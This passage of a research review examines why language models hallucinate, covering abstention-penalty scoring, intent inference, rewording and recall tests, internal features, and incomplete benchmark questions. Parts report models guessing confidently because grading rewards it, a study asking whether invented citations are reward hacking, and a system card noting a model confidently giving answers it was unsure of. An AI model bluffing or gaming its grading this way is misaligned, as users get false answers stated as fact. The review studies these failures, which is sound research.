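points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make abstention pay below a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, it is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3, as the *Nature* version has it.) If the assistant is 60% sure that the museum opens at nine, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% the value is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

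The scoring rule can make a large difference. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The last column shows their results with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Points per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

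o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%. But its error rate rose to 76.7%, so most of its earlier abstentions had probably been sensible.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score that response below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They want developers to penalize wrong answers in established tests and to state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric.

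To try this, they had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using the method. With a stated penalty of 1, the same method raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. The method also appeared to help when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is weaker evidence because the procedure then picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

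### Objections to the incentive argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer has to continue the text and cannot detect when it lacks the facts, so no reward can train it to abstain when it should. They propose an external "Licensing Oracle", which checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

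They are right that a better incentive doesn't supply a missing fact. But models can abstain when uncertain, as OpenAI had already pointed out in its own summary, also called *Why language models hallucinate*. GPT-5-mini did so on most SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard a learned "I don't know" as just another pattern of words, but it still spares the user a false answer if it comes at the right time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that models can act on a stated confidence threshold, though the prompt's wording mattered a great deal. Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained under the prompt written for GPT-4o, but with 13 of 20 paraphrases it abstained more than 80% of the time at the strictest threshold.

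In practice, models may not respond properly to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores on hard tests fell well below zero. Kalai and colleagues did see more abstention at higher thresholds in nearly every case, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four of their models would have scored better by never answering. These results don't refute the proposal, since a test can reward a skill that current models lack, but the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce that skill. According to the review in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one team stated the threshold during reinforcement learning and the model still didn't respond to it, while another had more success training a separate model for each penalty.

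Others doubt that benchmarks are the main incentive. Wei Xing, a mathematician, argues that users want confident answers and that checking confidence takes extra computation. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests that human graders may reward false answers they can't check. The post's author, who had read only the paper's abstract and introduction, also asks why leading models hallucinate less even as their benchmark scores rise. The *Nature* version acknowledges that hallucinations have fallen. The grading argument shows that accuracy tests encourage guessing, but not how strong this effect is compared with that of everything else developers do.

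In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. He tried to separate them using 900 questions and twelve versions of open models. Asking for citations sharply increased invented ones in models with further training but not in base models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the models with further training. However, further training did not increase invention most where he had expected the incentive to invent to be strongest. He concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, since the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

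### Inferring the intent and carrying it out

Kalai and colleagues start from a prompt and a set of valid responses. Liu and colleagues start one step earlier, with what the user wants. Let C be the conversation so far, I a possible intent and R a response. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I, C) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over all possible intents. Liu and colleagues then assume that once the intent is fixed, the rest of the conversation makes no difference to the response, so that P(R | I, C) ≈ P(R | I). This gives

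P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first factor, execution, is the chance of giving that response to a known intent. The second, inference, is the chance of settling on that intent.

Suppose a user asks "When does the museum open?" and wants the opening date of a new building. The model interprets the question as being about the date with probability 0.3 and about the daily hours with probability 0.7. It gives the right date 90% of the time under the first interpretation and never under the second, so the chance of a correct reply is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.27. Always giving the right date under the first interpretation would raise this only to 0.30, while increasing the probability of that interpretation to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81.

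The independence assumption is strong. If a search system puts an outdated page into the context, the assistant may give the wrong hour even though it understands the question perfectly. Its earlier mistakes in the conversation can also mislead it. Keeping C in the execution factor makes the formula exact again, but execution can then get worse as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues can attribute the decline in long conversations to inference only if execution stays roughly stable.

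### Information the user never supplied

Liu and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty about the user's intent, I, given the context, C, by its entropy, H(I | C). For a single conversation this is −Σ P(I | C) log₂ P(I | C), in bits. Suppose a town has an art museum and a maritime museum, and 70% of people who ask about "the museum" mean the art museum. If the context holds no other clue, the entropy is about 0.88 bits. The best strategy is to guess the art museum every time, which is wrong for 30% of users.

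A larger model receives the same words from both groups, so it can't tell them apart either. It may learn the 70% figure more accurately, but it can't guess right more than 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues also argue that scale makes the problem worse by tying the model more closely to an average user, but the entropy argument doesn't establish that. The argument also applies only to guesses, and a larger model might be better at noticing the ambiguity and asking "Which museum?"

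Liu and colleagues prefer to add the user's past conversations, because they think people expect an immediate answer. Extra information can't increase the entropy on average, but how much these conversations reduce it depends on the user. Years of questions about ships would help a lot, but a first-time visitor has no history to use. The limit also applies only when the information is absent. That may not be the case in Liu and colleagues' own experiments, where they write that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

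### Why neither argument can diagnose a single error

Kalai and colleagues prove bounds on error rates over many texts. An 18% minimum doesn't identify which answers will be wrong, or whether a model wrongly answered "At nine" because it never saw the fact, copied a mistake from its training text or tends to guess. Their framework also doesn't represent unstated intent. It labels each pair of prompt and response as either valid or erroneous, so if two people type the same question with different museums in mind, "At nine" gets the same label for both.

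Liu and colleagues' formula includes intent, but different causes can produce the same result. In the example of the new building, inference of 0.3 and execution of 0.9 gave a 27% chance of a correct reply, and swapping the two numbers gives the same chance. However, misreading the intent causes 70 of every 73 wrong replies in the original case and only 10 of every 73 after the swap. Even someone who knew both numbers could say only how likely each cause was for a particular wrong reply. A chat log doesn't contain these numbers, so estimating them takes an experiment, such as stating the request in full and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

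## Tests of whether the model could have answered correctly

A model that gives a wrong answer without a document to consult may not have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to produce it. The simplest test is to ask again in a different way. If the model now answers correctly, and neither luck nor a hint explains it, the model had stored the fact. Another wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because some other wording might have worked.

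The difference matters because a fact that the model failed to use may need only a different prompt or some time to reason.

### Known and unknown answers

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two classes. An error is HK⁻ if the model doesn't hold the correct answer, and HK⁺ if it holds the answer but gives a wrong one.

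One test of what a model knew gave it three worked examples and then asked it each question six times. The model chose the most probable word at each step in one attempt, and its word choice was partly random in the other five. If the correct answer never appeared, the error was labelled HK⁻. If it appeared all six times, the answer was counted as known. Cases in between were left out, which keeps the two classes well apart but excludes those that are hardest to diagnose.

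Next, they changed the prompt for the known questions. One version asked for factual answers, and another phrased the request as a fictional character might. A third told a story, with typos, about a student called Bob who needed only a passing grade on a test. The harshest placed three other questions with wrong answers before the real question. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small open models, got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the prompt and the question set. Even the request for factual answers produced errors. Gemma had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but it answered "pentagon" under this prompt.

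Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" regardless of problems in the text. This fixed 9% to 51% of the HK⁺ errors but at most 3.2% of the HK⁻ errors. Part of that gap comes from how they chose the questions, since the models had already answered the HK⁺ ones correctly six times. The version that asked for factual answers already contained nearly the same instruction, yet adding this one fixed 17% to 34% of the errors made there. Other phrasings worked just as well, so changing the prompt may matter more than what the instruction says.

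Two later papers also consider the model's certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the correct answer, and *HACK* (2025) sorts errors by both knowledge and certainty. A detector that treats certainty as a sign of truth can miss these high-certainty errors.

### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues turned the idea of asking again into a labelling procedure, which works as follows.

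1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, there is no error to label.
2. Write rewordings that keep the meaning and add no hints. Kim and colleagues generated 30 per question with AI tools and checked them.
3. Combine the rewordings with different instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and with five settings for how randomly the model picks its words.
4. Mark each answer as correct, openly unsure, or wrong without any sign of doubt.
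5. Assign one label to the question as a whole.

Let c₀ be the original prompt and c any of the tested prompts, including c₀. The symbol ∃ means "for at least one" and ∀ means "for every".

| Label | Formal condition | Name in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hallucination | c₀ correct | NH |
| Prompt-sensitive error | c₀ not correct, and ∃c: correct | Semantic illusion (SI) |
| Expressed uncertainty | ∀c: not correct, and ∃c: unsure | UNK |
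| Persistent error | ∀c: neither correct nor unsure | Confabulation (CF) |

Suppose an invented museum, the Port Ellery Maritime Museum, opened in 1987, and three models each answer the original question and ten rewordings of it. For simplicity, the instruction and settings stay the same. "The museum" stands for the full name.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: In which year did the museum open? | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
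| 1. What year did the museum open? | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 2. The museum opened in which year? | 1978 | 1979 | 1978 |
| 3. Name the year in which the museum opened. | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 4. In what year did the museum first open its doors? | **1987** | 1978 | 1978 |
| 5. When did the museum open? Give the year. | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 6. What was the museum's opening year? | 1978 | 1982 | I don't know |
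| 7. Which year saw the museum open? | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 8. In which year did the museum open to the public? | **1987** | 1978 | 1978 |
| 9. What is the year of the museum's opening? | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 10. The museum's opening took place in what year? | 1978 | 1979 | 1978 |
| **Label** | Prompt-sensitive | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |

If Model B answered "1987" to an eleventh rewording, its label would change to prompt-sensitive, and no later answer could change it back. Model C's label depends on a single expression of doubt, which overrides ten confident wrong answers. If a model first answers "I don't know" and then gets a rewording right, the rules label this a prompt-sensitive error and therefore a hallucination, although Kim and colleagues want to reserve that word for confident mistakes.

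### How stable the labels are

Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Neither model could look anything up. Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. Llama gave exactly the same text across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

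This means the test takes fairly little compute. But agreement with the full pool has to rise as the sample grows, because the sample comes from the same 30 rewordings. The result shows that ten rewordings can stand in for 30 of the same kind, not whether a very different prompt, such as a conversation about the museum's history, would have led the model to the answer.

A more serious problem is that a model can guess correctly by luck. Suppose it has no information about when the museum opened and picks independently from ten plausible years each time. The chance that it picks the right one at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten rewordings and about 96% with 30. Real models repeat their answers much more than this, so the true risk is lower, but trying many combinations of instructions and settings gives them more chances to guess correctly. Kim and colleagues checked that their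 rewordings did not, on average, make the right answer more probable. This is evidence against hidden hints, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

Among the prompt-sensitive errors, Gemma answered the typical question correctly for only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama for 13%. Those correct answers could be chance when the answer is a date or a name with few plausible candidates, but they are much better evidence that the model had stored the fact when the answer is an obscure surname. Comparing how often the right answer appears with how often each wrong one does would help to distinguish chance from stored knowledge.

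### What an invitation to say "I don't know" changes

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors under two schemes. The first used three instructions that asked only for an answer. The second added a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The labels with ten rewordings were as follows.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the invitation added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% |
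| Prompt-sensitive error | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Adding one instruction removed nearly all the persistent errors. It didn't add to the models' knowledge, since the share of questions they never answered correctly barely changed (38% under the first scheme and 36% under the second). Most of the errors that had seemed persistent were on questions where the model would express doubt when prompted to. This helps anyone who can add such an instruction, but a user who doesn't may still get the confident wrong answer, because the label is based on the most favourable prompt.

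The persistent share is therefore a poor measure of how much a model doesn't know. Kim and colleagues describe it as only an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because another rewording might still draw out the right answer. The 4% is misleading here because it omits questions that the model never answered correctly but admitted doubt about. Including them gives 36%, which could still be too low if lucky guesses removed some questions from the count.

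### Which errors the existing remedies correct

Kim and colleagues used the same labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original question. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the prompt-sensitive errors they had flagged, but only about 4% of the persistent ones. With the invitation included, the figures were about 30% and 2%.

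The gap is real but not very surprising. An error counts as persistent only after many prompts and settings have failed to fix it, which puts methods that add no information at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues point out that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword the question. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, the best result for these errors. That is low for methods meant to supply the missing fact, and Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether they actually supply it.

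On average, the uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to questions on which the model had openly expressed doubt, so a detector can look effective by flagging answers that already include a warning. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", these detectors missed about half of the remaining persistent errors, although results varied widely between methods.

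### Blaming the prompt or the model

According to Kim and colleagues, *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) attributes hallucinations either to prompting or to the model by measuring how errors change across prompts and across models. It attributes a model's errors to the prompt if they vary with the wording, and to the model if they continue under every prompt while another model does not make them.

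Comparing error rates across prompts and models helps in choosing what to change, but the prompt and the model can both contribute to an error. Suppose Model A gets 40% of questions wrong with a vague prompt and 10% with a clear one, while Model B gets 10% wrong with either. Using the clear prompt or switching to B would remove A's extra errors. These errors come from A's sensitivity to vague prompts, so neither the prompt nor the model explains them alone. The error rates also don't show whether A lacked a fact or failed to use it, unless someone checks that A, given the clear prompt, correctly answers the same questions it had got wrong.

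### Asking for the facts separately

A model might have learned each of the facts a question requires but fail to combine them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists.

In one example, the model has to decide whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both questions correctly but still chooses Einstein seems to have failed to use information it had.

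The researchers ran four models in two modes each, with web search off. They also repeated the main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model and mode | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Names-only errors where both separate answers were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 36% |
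| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 53% |

The error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The near-perfect results with profiles show that the models could follow the question and compare two people, but had difficulty recalling and using the right fact. Gemini's low error rate calls for some caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

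The last column is easy to misread because Gemini answered both separate questions correctly about 97% of the time, so most of its few errors were bound to fall among those cases. Knowing both facts still made a large difference. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose the wrong scientist 6% of the time when it had both facts right and 37% of the time when it didn't.

Some correct answers to the separate questions may be lucky guesses too, because the questions were yes-or-no. GPT-5.2 with high thinking made 300 errors. It got both separate facts right in 159 of these cases and exactly one right in 133. If it knew one fact and guessed the other at random in those 133 cases, a similar number of the 159 would be lucky guesses. For Claude with high thinking, luck could explain all 66 errors with both facts right, since there were 107 with one right. It couldn't explain Gemini's 74 errors with both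 facts right, since there were only 18 with one right. The models may also have been firmly mistaken about the separate facts, in which case luck matters less. Asking each separate question several times would have largely shown which answers were guesses.

Hu and colleagues think that models can answer from a familiar association instead of the fact that decides the question. Their results contradicted the simplest version of this idea, that models just pick the more famous person. All eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. More specific associations, such as the one between a scientist and a prize, could still explain the errors, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because they couldn't inspect the training data.

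They also wrote 500 everyday questions that state the deciding fact in the prompt. The questions are similar to asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the short distance suggests walking but the car has to be there. Error rates ran from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A missing fact about the situation can't explain these errors, though a few of the official answers are debatable, such as one that rules out walking over to speak to someone who is operating captions during a live show.

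### Facts a model can complete but not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a more generous test of what a model has stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave the model the passage leading up to each one, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model completed the sentence, and in the other it answered a question placed at the end of the passage. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the network, if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct.

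A fact counted as known only if the model passed a harder test, which was to answer four questions without the passage, again getting each right more than half the time. Two questions followed the direction of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they failed the harder test for roughly a quarter to a third of those facts. With reasoning, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of those it hadn't encoded. That difference suggests reasoning helps a model find stored facts and doesn't just give it more chances to guess.

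Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for popular pages. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Completing a passage is weaker evidence that the model has stored a fact than answering a question without the passage, because the passage may contain clues. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the passage. The harder test is also strict, because a model fails on a fact if it misses any one of four questions. GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of its encoded facts when the questions ran only in the original direction, so the reverse questions don't account for the whole gap. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour for training, so models are much more likely to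 have stored them than the opening hours of a small-town museum.

The rewording test seems to conflict with a result from Calderon and colleagues, but the two are compatible if phrasing often changes individual answers but seldom makes a model better overall. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. Those tests compared the spread of scores over the whole benchmark, which can stay the same if rewording corrects one answer and makes another wrong. Kim and colleagues also accept a single correct answer, while Calderon and colleagues require a majority, and the two teams mostly tested models of very different strength.

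The two tests can also give different results for the same fact. A model might give the wrong year under all 30 rewordings, then complete the sentence correctly when given the passage. Kim and colleagues would label the error persistent, while Calderon and colleagues would say that the model had stored the fact but couldn't recall it. So anyone who writes that a model doesn't know something should always describe how the model was asked.

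### Signals inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for signs of knowledge without relying only on its answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with small Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

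They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. Some features responded almost only to known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and others almost only to unknown ones, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of item.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affected the answers by changing the features' strength while the model was running. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline almost every question in a set about unfamiliar names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers also changed random features for comparison. The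 changes were about twice the size of the network's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the other two models. Still, the experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

However, a model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about it. It could have learned the maritime museum's town and most famous ship, but not its opening year. If recognising a name is enough to suppress an "I don't know", the model would be likely to make a confident mistake when the name is familiar but the detail is missing. The experiment fits this explanation but didn't test it directly.

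A separate feature came closer to predicting errors on individual questions. In an earlier Gemma chat model, its score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The feature also responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause investigators hadn't found.

Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal activity to tell correct answers, HK⁺ errors and HK⁻ errors apart. The classifiers were right 60% to 70% of the time under the harshest prompt and about 50% under the milder ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Models differed widely in which questions they got wrong despite knowing the answer, so a classifier trained on one model's own errors worked better than one trained on a generic collection. The follow-up paper, *HACK*, reports that altering a model's internal activity only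 slightly reduced HK⁻ errors, as one would expect if the model lacks the fact.

Internal signals may also help detect persistent errors, where the wording of the answer shows no sign of the error. Among the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues compared, those that use internal activity detected these errors best. But on Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, three detectors based on internal activity scored only between 0.57 and 0.66 on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance. A checker that could read both scientists' profiles scored 0.99. With current methods, when the relevant facts are available, checking the answer against them will usually work better than examining the network's internal activity.

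### Where hallucination rates stand in late 2026

The hallucination rates of current models depend on the questions and on how often a model declines to answer. Recent system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, show uneven progress.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the scientist test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of another Anthropic card, Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. But Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The rewording test would count these as confident answers, because it checks only whether the model expresses doubt in words.

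A single score can hide an increase in false answers. In the card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without documents, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model goes from 60 right and 10 wrong out of 100 questions to 66 right and 17 wrong. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it falls only from 50 to 49, but the user sees 70% more false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe this trade-off between guessing and abstaining.

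Comparing models from different developers is even harder. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra are the best results across different amounts of reasoning. These scores may differ from what users get at the setting they choose. In the scientist test, for example, more thinking sharply reduced Claude's errors but slightly increased Gemini's. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also told Fortune that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark.

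## Experiments that remove or supply missing information

A model can have stored the right fact and still give a wrong answer. The question may be unclear about which fact the user wants, the model may overlook part of the question, or a search system may supply the wrong pages. Researchers can tell these causes apart by adding or removing one piece of information in the model's input, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer changes.

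### Questions without their subject

Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from each question but kept the same answer key, so each question can be compared with its original version. For example, the official answer to "Of which tribe was this chief?" is still "Apache", even without Geronimo's name. They tested five open models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super).

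| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for information, declined or gave no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

Removing the subject made the models attempt far fewer questions and get a larger share of those wrong. Because they attempted fewer, counting only wrong answers would make them look slightly more reliable.

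The rise from 39.1% to 52.0% is also an imperfect measure of the effect of removing information, because the stripped questions that the models chose to answer may have been easier or harder than the rest. A better comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model attempted both versions. In 97 of them, the model was right with the complete question and wrong with the stripped one, and in 20 the reverse was true. The difficulty of the question can't explain that imbalance. The effect varied a lot between models. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, but Nemotron's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

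An answer to a stripped question can be true and still be marked wrong. If a model interprets the question as being about Sitting Bull and answers "Lakota", the answer is correct for Sitting Bull but doesn't match the answer key. Some of the 52% are therefore intent mismatches rather than failures of memory. The study can't show how many, because the models so rarely named the person they had assumed.

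The raters also recorded whether each answer sounded unsure. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to stripped questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. So a user couldn't tell from the wording that the model had guessed at missing information. This is consistent with training that rewards guessing, but the study didn't test the cause. The set-up may also have discouraged the models from asking clarifying questions, since all five ran with as little reasoning as possible and were told to answer "accurately and concisely".

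All these figures use the labels corrected after the audit, which found that both raters had counted requests for information as wrong answers. An earlier public version of the study used the uncorrected labels.

Automatic graders can also mistake extra detail for hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test with 138 answers that two human annotators had both judged free of hallucination. GPT-5 mini compared them with reference answers and flagged about 53% as hallucinated. After another model cut each answer down to its core, typically removing two-thirds of the text, GPT-5 mini flagged only about 23%. It had often treated details as errors because the reference answer didn't mention them. A cautious reply that gave the hours of both museums could fail for the same reason.

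### What pairing adds

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *What Makes a Good Query?* but didn't alter what the questions asked for. They took 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets and had a language model label each for features such as negation, nested clauses and lack of specificity. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each query. They called a query "safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

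Of all the features, lack of specificity had the strongest link to higher risk, with an odds ratio of 2.38. At that ratio, if 20% of specific queries were risky, about 37% of vague ones would be.

Vague questions may differ from specific ones in other ways. Suppose the people who wrote one dataset chose obscure films and also tended to leave out the year. GPT-4o might fail because the films are obscure, but the missing year would appear to be the cause. The figure of 2.38 does not account for which dataset each query came from. Watson and colleagues also adjusted for the dataset and type of task, and compared queries whose other features were similar, and vague queries still did worse. But these adjustments deal only with differences that the researchers measured, and the paper rightly describes its findings as associations.

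Pairing also controls for unmeasured differences, since Geronimo is equally obscure in both versions of the question. But the paired questions are somewhat less realistic. Few people would open a conversation with "Of which tribe was this chief?", whereas the queries that Watson and colleagues studied at least came from existing datasets. The two studies support each other, and the paired one is better evidence that missing information causes the extra errors.

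### Incomplete questions in benchmarks

If many test questions are incomplete, published error rates include some errors caused by the question writers' omissions rather than by the models. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) looked for such questions in four widely used benchmarks. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key lists Manchester City.

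They distinguish four ways a question can be incomplete. It can lack a necessary part ("what's the capital?"), contain a name with several referents ("the Giants" could be the football team or the baseball team), leave the perspective open (a war can "break out" politically or militarily), or depend on an unstated standard (the "best" smartwatches). A small model, Qwen3-4B, then classified 3,824 questions as complete or incomplete. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA sample and 53.4% of FRAMES as incomplete. These are rough estimates, because the model agreed with existing labels only 71% of the time, and 77% on a smaller set that an expert had checked.

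Next, the researchers had one model rewrite each incomplete question to supply the missing information, and another model answer the rewritten question. The scores below measure how much each answer's wording overlaps with the official answer's.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
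| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions. Rewriting the questions produced large gains, but the model that rewrote them could see the official answers, so it may have added hints as well as missing details. The researchers checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out only the most obvious hints. Rewriting questions that were already complete in the same way would have shown how much the rewriting model's access to the answers helps by itself.

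Rewriting can also hide a mistake in the answer key. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini's answer was Wagner, who wrote "Here Comes the Bride", but the key lists only Mendelssohn, who wrote the other piece. A rewriter with access to the key can steer the question towards Mendelssohn, which raises the score even though Gemini's original answer was reasonable. For these reasons, the results are best read as an upper limit on what clearer questions would achieve, as Huang and colleagues describe them.

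### Missing details in longer tasks

An incomplete request can matter more when the model spends a long time on it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. To learn what people leave out, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. In 176 cases, the final version of a question contained information missing from the first. The missing information included a limit, such as a time period or place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

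They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave three agents both the original and the reduced questions. A grader scored every report against the complete question. Removing even one detail, such as the time period or the technical term, made the reports significantly less useful for the original purpose. But when they removed every such detail, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for another, and neither change was statistically significant.

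Wen and colleagues conclude that incomplete questions do not lead to more hallucination, which is true if hallucination means a claim that its source doesn't support. In the wider sense, it would be more accurate to say that the missing details produced intent mismatches. The agents wrote well-sourced reports on a slightly different subject than the user intended, so checking the citations would not reveal the problem.

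Their account of why this happens is less certain. They traced each word in the agents' searches to the user's question, earlier searches or retrieved documents, and attributed the remaining words to stored knowledge. When the questions were incomplete, fewer words came from the user and more from stored knowledge. Some of that shift is automatic, because an incomplete question has fewer words to copy.

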